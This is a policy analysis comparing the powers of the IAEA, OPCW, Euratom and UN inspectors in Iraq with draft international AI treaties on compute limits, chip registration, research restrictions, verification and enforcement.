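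Jianyun Huang, a Chinese international lawyer, recommends this pattern for AI in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). States would first agree on a framework convention, then add duties through protocols as consensus allowed. This method gets reluctant governments to join, but their duties can also shrink if they withdraw their consent. Iran, for example, signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and has not applied it since February 2021. Huang would also leave military AI to other treaties, so inspectors could not reach the computing clusters that rival governments worry about most.

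Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who informs the Board, on which 35 governments sit. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it "shall report" this to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly (Article XII.C, quoted in ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). The Board can also cut off the Agency's assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council decides on any stronger measures.

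### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In September Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the deal void on 20 November. The United States and Israel began new attacks on 28 February 2026.

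The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) reports that Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but that inspectors entered only the Bushehr power plant during the reporting period. Damage from the June 2025 attacks explains only part of the lost access, because 13 of the 22 facilities were unaffected. The Agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was, and it did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. It used commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

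Iran told the Agency in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Agency accepted that the situation was unprecedented but said Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. By September the Agency saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged plants, according to the joint Western statement delivered by Farrey (2026), *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*. Treaty law favours the Agency, but Iran controls access to the tunnels.

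The Board was slow to use its strongest measure, a report to the UN Security Council. It put off reporting Iran several times to give the country a chance to cooperate, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts, although the four Western sponsors considered the report mandatory. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send it, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. After a similar report in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action is unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it.

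A new resolution might change little. The Security Council's resolutions of 2006 to 2010 already order Iran to suspend enrichment, and the Agency cannot find out whether it has. Those resolutions came back into force on 28 September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025).

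Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September 2026 but to no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). In its November report, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that Iran might readmit them in small steps. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged plants until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's conditions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. A senior Iranian legislator said parliament could quickly pass a law on leaving the NPT if the leadership decided to, according to Kommersant.

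The IAEA's power in Iran came from the agreements Iran had accepted, but it largely disappeared even though the main one, the safeguards agreement, stayed in force. Iran's cooperation had depended on a political bargain that the war destroyed. The bombing also gives governments a new reason to refuse to declare their facilities, because Iran had declared the enrichment plants that American aircraft hit. The attackers might well have found these plants without the declarations, but a government that had to register its largest data centres would worry about giving its enemies a list of targets.

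### Chemical weapons: a challenge nobody has made

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for great powers. Its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, monitored its members as they destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States finished last, in July 2023. OPCW inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, inks or plastics.

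The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW the strongest inspection right in any worldwide arms treaty. Under Article IX, any party can ask for a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not, in another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse. It may get as little as twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and must give them access within the site no later than 108 hours after they arrive. The Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The host can protect secrets through managed access, for example by covering equipment, switching off computers or letting inspectors choose a random sample of rooms.

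No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years. A state that requests one has to reveal some of what its intelligence services know, and if inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and cleared its rival. It may also face a challenge in return. States have preferred milder procedures. When someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to analyse samples there instead of demanding entry to a Russian laboratory. A right to request challenge inspections of data centres could go unused for the same reasons, especially since a false alarm would expose a company's commercial secrets.

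The OPCW gained its most important new power through a vote of its members. Investigators had established that chemical weapons were being used in Syria's civil war, but the OPCW's fact-finding mission had no mandate to say who was using them. A joint body with the UN did name culprits, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's members, who decided on 27 June 2018, by 82 votes to 24, that the secretariat should identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The majority was 77 per cent, above the two-thirds of members present and voting that the convention requires on matters of substance.

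Russia argued that attributing attacks was a new function, which belonged to the Security Council and needed an amendment to the convention. A single party can block such an amendment by voting against it. The majority relied on the clause that directs the Conference of the States Parties to oversee the convention and promote its object and purpose. Its argument resembles the doctrine of implied powers, although no court tested it. Attribution seems closer to the OPCW's work than the legality of nuclear weapons was to the WHO's, since an organisation that supervises a ban on chemical weapons needs to know who broke it. In April 2020 the new team named the Syrian air force as responsible for three attacks in 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's right to vote. The suspension did not stop Bashar al-Assad's government. OPCW teams saw previously undeclared sites only after rebels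 overthrew him in December 2024 and the new authorities let them in.

The OPCW can also update its lists of controlled chemicals without asking every parliament. A change takes effect if no party objects within 90 days, and if one does, the Conference decides. In November 2019 the Conference added the Novichok family of nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury, and the change bound all parties from June 2020. A compute treaty could put its FLOP threshold in an annex that can be updated the same way.

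The OPCW's powers thus come from what its treaty says, especially its voting rules. It began identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks because 82 governments voted for this. No government has been willing to request a challenge inspection, so the OPCW has never carried one out.

### Euratom's hold on companies

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, shows how far a treaty can extend an international body's authority inside member states. Six governments founded it in 1957 alongside the European Economic Community, and all 27 EU members now belong to it. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and deal directly with the companies that run reactors and fuel plants.

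Operators must send the European Commission their plant designs and keep records of their ores and nuclear fuel. Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. National officials may accompany them but may not delay them. If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself, and the member state has to ensure that the inspectors get in.

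The Commission can also punish a company without going through its government. Under Article 83, it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under an outside administrator for up to four months, and finally withdraw its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel plant at Lingen in Germany under administration after enriched uranium had left it without proper records. The company sued and lost. In 2006 the Commission warned the operator of Sellafield in England over its accounting for nuclear material.

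Under Article 86 of the Euratom treaty, the Community owns all special fissile materials (plutonium and enriched uranium) subject to its safeguards, but not natural uranium. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they keep to the treaty. A French power company therefore pays for its fuel, burns it in its own reactor and keeps the profit, and rarely has reason to notice the Community's title. Community ownership was less unusual in 1957 than it seems now, because American law then reserved ownership of such material to the federal government. Euratom's title mostly reinforces its right to take fuel away from a company that breaks the rules, whereas Baruch's authority would have run the mines itself.

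States could copy this arrangement for AI. A treaty might give the AI body title to all chips above a certain performance, while companies could still buy, use and profit from them. A company that trained a forbidden model would lose its right of use. This would help only if courts in the places where the chips were located recognised the body's title. German and French judges recognise Euratom's title because they already apply European law, but American and Chinese judges would need a rule in their domestic law requiring them to recognise the AI body's.

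Euratom also has a large gap, because Article 84 exempts material for defence purposes. The Commission's inspectors therefore don't follow plutonium into the French weapons programme. In the civil sector, they check that companies use material as declared, but a national regulator decides whether anyone may build a reactor. However, the Commission must approve the techniques for reprocessing spent fuel, and the Euratom Supply Agency must sign most contracts for nuclear material.

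Of the five bodies, Euratom depends most on its legal form, if form means how an instrument works rather than what its founders called it. Its clauses take effect because they belong to a legal order with a common court whose orders national officials obey. If the same clauses were in an ordinary treaty between rivals, inspectors who were refused entry would have to wait while diplomats negotiated.

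### Inspectors in Iraq under Resolution 687

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any means of making nuclear weapons. A UN Special Commission would inspect and supervise their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. An embargo on Iraq's oil exports would stay in place until Iraq complied.

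Iraq formally accepted the terms, but the Council had adopted them under the Charter's rules on threats to peace and would have considered them binding anyway. The Council also revised the terms quickly. When Iraq hid equipment, the Council found it in breach in Resolution 707 of August 1991 and demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. A month later, Iraqi soldiers held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents on the bomb programme. The team left with the documents after the Council pressed Iraq. Over the following years, inspectors supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents and uncovered much of a biological programme that Iraq had denied having.

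No other international inspectors have had comparable powers over an unwilling government for so long, but the great powers' support for them weakened while their legal mandate was still in force. France and Russia came to favour easing the sanctions. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Early the next year, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the Special Commission, which relied on experts lent by governments, as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's leaders. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new commission, this time as UN employees, and found no stockpiles. The inspections had achieved more than Washington believed, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Its own survey team later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

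Security Council resolutions also bind Iran, with much the same legal force as those on Iraq. But Iraq in 1991 had just lost a war to a coalition that all five permanent members had supported or tolerated, and it could not sell its oil without the inspectors' approval. Political backing explains most of what the inspectors could do in Iraq.

### Counting inspection clauses

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at arms control as a whole. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. More than 20 teams used it in April 2026 for a two-day online exercise on AI governance, according to the Centre's *AMC Data*. Each of its 99 entries, dating from 1959 to 2015, is a compliance mechanism, meaning one arrangement in a treaty for checking that parties keep their promises. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial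 Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, counts 33 treaties in the data, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31 agreements.

Researchers coded who carries out inspections under 99 treaty mechanisms. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In treaties with more parties, they do so under 53 per cent of the 38 mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspects under 26 per cent and an existing outside organisation under 21 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference by noting that two governments can organise mutual visits more easily than a hundred can, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

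Going by precedent, an agreement between only the United States and China would have no shared inspectorate. The Soviet Union and the United States managed without one under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

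States also monitor each other from a distance through national technical means, which are a government's own satellites and listening posts. All 10 clauses in the data that forbid interference with these means, and all 7 bans on concealment, are in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would put a non-interference clause in a multilateral AI treaty, so that no member could lawfully obstruct others' efforts to track power use and chips. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Institutions run only 21 per cent of all mechanisms, but Chennery and colleagues found that they have 9 of the 13 for challenge verification.

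These counts record what negotiators wrote, so the OPCW's unused challenge right can count as much as a right that inspectors use every week. Many of the bilateral treaties also involve the same two superpowers, so the 61 mechanisms are not all independent of one another. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues also tried to measure strength. They combined six variables into a score: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the inspectors' independence, how automatic the triggers are, provisions on national technical means, and the phases of the treaty covered. Users of their tool can change the weights, so any ranking depends partly on the user's view of what matters.

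The teams drew different lessons. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee AI laboratories bilaterally and build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient and want a new organisation on the OPCW's model. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, send inspectors when something looked wrong, and automatically start a challenge inspection when compute data crossed a set threshold. Automatic inspections would address the weakness in the OPCW's system, because no government would have to make the accusation. But somebody would still have to set the threshold, and a state could refuse entry, as Iran has.

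### Where chips differ from uranium

Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, so finding it in the wrong place is close to proof of a weapons programme. The same cluster of chips, however, can train a medical model and then a cyberweapon without any change in hardware. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance.

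Uranium also leaves traces, and IAEA inspectors found particles in Iran at places where work had stopped years earlier. A chip keeps no such record of a training run once its owner has cleared the memory, and logs can be false. An AI inspectorate would need either to monitor the run as it happened or to have records that the operator could not alter. After eighteen months without access, as in Iran, it might never be able to reconstruct what had happened. Meanwhile, someone could have copied the finished model to another country, which they could not do with nuclear material.

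The IAEA's 25-kilogram figure is based on physics that does not change, but the equivalent number for chips falls as developers improve their methods. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a training run that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29,000 H100 chips for a hundred days, would need about 9,700 chips after one year and 3,200 after two. The body would have to revise its rules several times before states had finished ratifying the first version, so the OPCW's procedure for amending its lists is a better model than the IAEA's separate protocols.

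Chips are in some respects easier to control than nuclear material. Few countries can make advanced chips, whereas many have uranium deposits. Chips also become outdated within perhaps five years, while plutonium stays usable in weapons for thousands, so hidden stocks of chips lose their value unless the owner can replace them.

An international AI body would cost more to staff than the IAEA or OPCW. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at those two agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits most staff to seven years. Even with Euratom's rights of access, an AI body would learn very little if none of its staff could read a training log.

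The table compares the five bodies' powers over the technology each was meant to control.

| Function | Baruch's authority (never created) | IAEA | OPCW | Euratom | UN inspections in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | As owner, manager and inspector | At declared sites, and more widely under an Additional Protocol | At declared sites and chemical plants; challenge inspections never used | Directly with civil operators | Anywhere in Iraq |
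| Making rules | For the activities it ran or licensed | States, by agreement | States, by treaty, with majority decisions inside it | Commission regulations that the Council approves | Security Council |
| Revising rules | Could redraw the line between safe and dangerous work | New duties need each state's acceptance | Can change chemical lists for all parties | By new regulation | Security Council |
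| Licensing or forbidding projects | Yes | No | No, states apply the ban at home | Only some techniques and supply contracts | Council banned whole programmes |
| Deciding that a breach occurred | Yes, as proposed | Board of Governors | Members' organs; secretariat attributes attacks in Syria | Commission, under court review | Security Council |
| Enforcing | Security Council, without a veto | Limited penalties; otherwise Security Council | Suspends rights; grave cases go to the UN | Commission penalises companies; states carry out its orders | Embargo and military force by UN members |
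| Main source of power | Text only, without backing | Texts each state accepted, while politics allows | Text and majority support | Legal form, together with the text | Political backing for a binding order |

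## What powers do the drafted AI treaties give a central body?

Governments have not yet negotiated an AI treaty that would create a body with powers like those of the IAEA or the OPCW, but private researchers have drafted several. The two most complete drafts would let an international body approve training runs, order data centres to switch off chips it cannot check, and tighten the limits it sets almost immediately. Both leave enforcement mostly to individual governments.

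### Four drafts and their central organs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that governments ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10²¹. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications. It would not create an agency, but members would promise to negotiate one in good faith. Until they agreed on one, each government would report its own chips and enforce the cap at home.

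*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper's own treaty is a list of provisions, not a drafted text, and doesn't specify a threshold figure. A developer could exceed the threshold unless AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

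The other two texts come from people connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a reworked version published for MIRI's governance team in November 2025. Most of the articles match and have the same numbers, but the two texts put different governments in charge.

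The book's version, the agency treaty, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. All members sit in a Conference with one vote each. An Executive Council of fifteen makes most decisions by simple majority. Five of its seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto in this body, and ten go to members elected for two years. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General carries out the inspections.

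The November version, the coalition agreement, has no Conference with voting powers. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. They may admit others. A Coalition Technical Body, also under a Director-General, coordinates the inspections that member governments carry out.

### Limits on training, chips and research

Article IV of both texts bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which are already public, whereas Miotti's treaty would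 forbid possessing them.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. The conditional treaty does rely on ability tests, carried out during development. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science behind such tests is immature, and that the UK's institute has said its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. A count of training operations is a cruder measure of danger, but two governments that distrust each other could at least agree on the number.

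A low limit also makes inspection harder. Under the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 chips for a hundred days and draws about 0.4 megawatts, so inspectors could not rely on spotting a huge building with its own power line. Both texts therefore track the chips themselves. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

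Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies could still own their clusters, but might have to move small ones into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

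Article VII would require operators to accept continuous on-site checks on how the chips are used, through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If these checks cannot rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The IAEA has no such power to shut down a plant when it cannot account for the plant's uranium.

The two texts have different rules for licensing medium-sized runs. Under the agency treaty, a government reports the run to the agency, which can refuse the run if agency staff do not get enough access to the data. If the agency does not answer within thirty days, the run is approved, but the agency can extend the deadline any number of times. Under the coalition agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian bank that wanted to train a model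 with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both inspectors.

Article VIII restricts research, because better methods would let people train dangerous models with less compute. A research division would classify restricted projects as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor them, or banned. The agency treaty covers any improvement in the methods behind leading models, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The coalition agreement restricts only work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it expressly permits research on applications such as drug discovery. In both texts, each government sets its own penalties.

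### Lowering the limit tenfold

Suppose that on 1 March the technical staff find that models trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP have become dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The Brazilian bank is forty days into an approved hundred-day run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 145 chips. It has already used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the new limit.

Under the agency treaty, the Director-General may make this change alone if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change binds Brazil the same day. Neither full text exempts runs that were lawful when they began. Once Brazil knows that the run exceeds the limit, it must report the run and halt it, and the bank may resume only with the agency's approval.

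The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of members present and voting. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so six votes could make the lower limit permanent, even if the United States and China both voted against it. Brazil has a vote only if it holds one of the elected seats. Under the OPCW's procedure for its chemical lists, Brazil could force a vote of all member states.

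The coalition agreement has the same emergency rule, but after thirty days both the United States and China have to approve the change. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴ at the end of March. Either can also veto the technical body's decisions, though the text leaves open whether they can do so during the thirty days. Brazil has no vote at any stage, but it can complain to the Council or withdraw with a year's notice.

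Neither text stops the Director-General from reissuing the same change after it lapses. Under the agency treaty, a two-thirds vote of the Council can remove a Director-General who abuses the power. Under the coalition agreement, both governments must consent to removal, so either could keep an official it supported in office, although the other could still veto that official's decisions.

Under Miotti's treaty, governments would discuss the lower limit at a yearly meeting in Geneva. The text has no voting rule, so the Vienna Convention's default would probably apply and a government that declined the change could keep the old limit. The agency that members had promised to negotiate could adjust the limit itself. In the conditional treaty, the safety institutes would revise the threshold. The bank would then face more audits but could carry on unless an audit found an unacceptable risk. Scholefield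 and colleagues don't explain what happens if the institutes disagree. This matters because, when they wrote, China had no official institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

The new limit does not bind the bank directly under any of the four drafts. Brazil has to stop the run, and Brazilian law determines how quickly it can.

### Breaches and the use of force

Under Article X of the two full texts, a government that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection. The agency treaty requires a majority of the Council to approve it. The coalition agreement requires approval from both Council members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The host must open the site within 24 hours, but it may reject individual inspectors and need not accept more than twenty challenges a year.

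Both drafts make a challenge inspection harder to start than at the OPCW, where only a three-quarters vote can stop one. But the Council may also propose one based on its staff's analysis, so no single government would have to make the accusation.

The Council also decides whether a member has broken the rules. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove intent. The Council can order more monitoring, require a member to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what both texts call Protective Actions. Under the coalition agreement these decisions need consensus, so presumably the Council could not find the United States or China in breach over that country's objection.

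Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A government may take them on "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. They are a last resort, but in an emergency the government need not try sanctions first or wait for a ruling. It must publicly explain the action and stop when the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, an arrangement Kelsen would have recognised as self-help. Under the coalition agreement, a finding that an American strike was unjustified would need the United States to vote for it.

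Both drafts base the power to use force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as one. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so the drafts could not legalise force that the Charter forbids, least of all against a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues reply that governments will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that written conditions deter cheating and reduce abuse. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 as a precedent, but the IAEA lost most of its access to Iran's nuclear sites as a result of those strikes.

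The coalition agreement's list of possible verification methods includes devices on chips that would let the Council disable the chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. This is the agreement's one enforcement power that would not depend on soldiers or customs officers. The Council could use the devices only if the United States and China agreed, and reliable versions do not yet exist.

### How centralised are the drafts?

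The table scores the drafts on the six functions as before, but gives half a point when a common organ shares a function with governments.

| Function | Miotti's compute cap | Conditional treaty | Agency treaty | Coalition agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | States report: 0 | National institutes audit models: ½ | Agency: 1 | Technical body coordinates states' inspectors: ½ |
| Making rules | States: 0 | States: 0 | Conference adopts annexes, but new articles need every member: ½ | Council of two: 1 |
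| Revising rules | States, until an agency exists: 0 | Institutes set the threshold: ½ | Director-General, then Council majority: 1 | Director-General, then both Council members: 1 |
| Licensing or forbidding projects | States: 0 | Institutes judge, states pause: ½ | Agency: 1 | US and Chinese inspectors, with the technical body: ½ |
| Deciding that a breach occurred | States negotiate: 0 | No organ named: 0 | Council majority: 1 | Council, if both members agree: 1 |
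| Enforcing | States: 0 | States: 0 | Council recommends, states act: ½ | Council recommends, states act: ½ |
| Total | 0 | 1½ | 5 | 4½ |

The two full treaty texts receive similar scores only because the scoring treats all members alike. The agency could outvote any government, including those of the United States and China. The coalition's Council could outvote neither the United States nor China. Almost the only way either country could be constrained against its will is if the other's inspector refused to approve a medium-sized training run.

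None of the drafts makes its rules supreme over national law or creates a court that could annul the organs' decisions. A country that thought the Council had wrongly taken its chips could appeal only to the Council itself. The drafts differ more on the checklist's other five constitutional features.

| Feature | Miotti's compute cap | Conditional treaty | Agency treaty | Coalition agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
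| Direct effect | No | No | No, except perhaps a clause that voids secrecy contracts | No, with the same possible exception |
| Rule-making without fresh consent | Only once an agency exists | Institutes set the threshold | Yes, by Council majority | Yes, for everyone but the US and China |
| Amendment by majority | No | Not specified | No, one member can block | Two governments can amend for all |
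| Restricted exit | Six months' notice | Not specified | A year's notice and the loss of large chip clusters | A year's notice and the loss of large chip clusters |
| Effect on non-members | None | None specified | No chips from members; exposed to Protective Actions | No chips from members; exposed to Protective Actions |

The clause on secrecy contracts protects whistleblowers by declaring that any agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation "shall be void and unenforceable". A legislature would word a rule for private contracts the same way.

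The coalition agreement has an unusual amendment rule, as the table's row on amendments shows. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for all members as soon as the United States and China agree on it. Other governments may suggest amendments, but the Council "is not obligated to adopt" them. The UN Charter, by contrast, requires two-thirds of all members to ratify an amendment. The coalition agreement is therefore an ordinary treaty for the United States and China, who must consent to any change, but it resembles a constitution for the other members, who have no vote on amendments.

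### What inspectors could check

These powers are useful only if someone can detect violations. A central body could do most of this checking at declared sites and along the supply chain. Inspectors could count the chips that leave the factories. In a data centre, they could compare power use and network traffic with what the operator declared, and rerun a sample of the declared calculations to see whether the results match. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Slower connections would therefore make large training runs impractical while still letting a company run finished models for its customers.

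For some years, most of this would require people on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip devices able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware devices as the least feasible verification method, behind inspections, satellite and other remote sensing, and customs and financial records. So the methods closest to use are mainly ones that national governments already operate.

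Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, though some are not ready for use. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Resident auditors could work on site, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. An AI system could screen the company's code and report only possible violations, and staff could register controlled projects in advance. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared research does not explain. Five more measures apply to declared chips. An international body could run most of these seventeen if the companies let its staff in.

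Eight measures target covert projects, and the central body would depend on others to carry them out. Finding an undeclared project takes satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Scher and colleagues note that no international agency has ever had an intelligence service good enough for this, and they leave the work to governments, which would want to watch their rivals anyway. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones are progressively harder to find. Both full texts forbid members from interfering with each other's satellites and sensors, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers could report to either the central body or a government.

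Even a complete register of chips would not be enough to monitor research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s, while the draft treaties require registration only above sixteen. Inspectors would have to monitor people instead, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands could advance the field. He guesses that criminalizing the research would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

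The number of researchers may soon matter less. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then need to know what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The coalition agreement has few rules for this. Its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, or even impossible, the longer governments waited.

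### Objections to the drafts

Both full texts would allow scientists to be interviewed about their work and their employment to be tracked, which few democracies do in peacetime. Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider this one unavoidable, because better methods would otherwise cancel out the limit on compute. They removed a provision in the earlier text that would also have let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts. They answer the charge that the system would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. That argument is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is near. A government could use a list of its AI researchers, and a right to question them, for its own purposes long before superintelligence exists.

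The coalition agreement lets the technical body give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and rely more on automated checks there. The drafters concede that unequal treatment might look unfair and weaken the agreement. This arrangement would also make verification weakest at the sites that rivals fear most.

A country that stays out could defeat the scheme's purpose by building a single superintelligence. The drafters expect almost every country to follow the United States and China in joining, partly because only members could buy chips. They propose that Taiwan, which could not easily sign, accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants through an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. Denying chips to outsiders would work as long as members control the chip factories, but the drafters admit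 that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

The coalition agreement is hardest to defend against the objection that it privileges the great powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and that an agreement few governments can modify adapts faster. Both points are fair, and Washington and Beijing would be more likely to sign a text under which they cannot be outvoted. But the technical body must also pass everything it learns to those two governments, unfiltered. Details of a French company's training run would go to the countries where its main competitors are based. The agency treaty would keep such information confidential unless it revealed a violation, and it gives France a permanent seat on the Council.

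Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign, and they sketch one possible path in six stages. The first consists of joint declarations and early research on verification. The second adds secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China were still trying to set up in November 2026 would belong in this stage. The ban on large training runs would take effect in the fourth.

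## What would a constitution for AI add, and what are its dangers?

The two full draft treaties would stop everyone from building superintelligence. Other writers expect somebody to build it anyway, and ask what founding document should bind whoever controls it. Their proposals would give a common body more power than any organisation governments have created, although several could still be written as treaties.

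### How an AI project could become a world government

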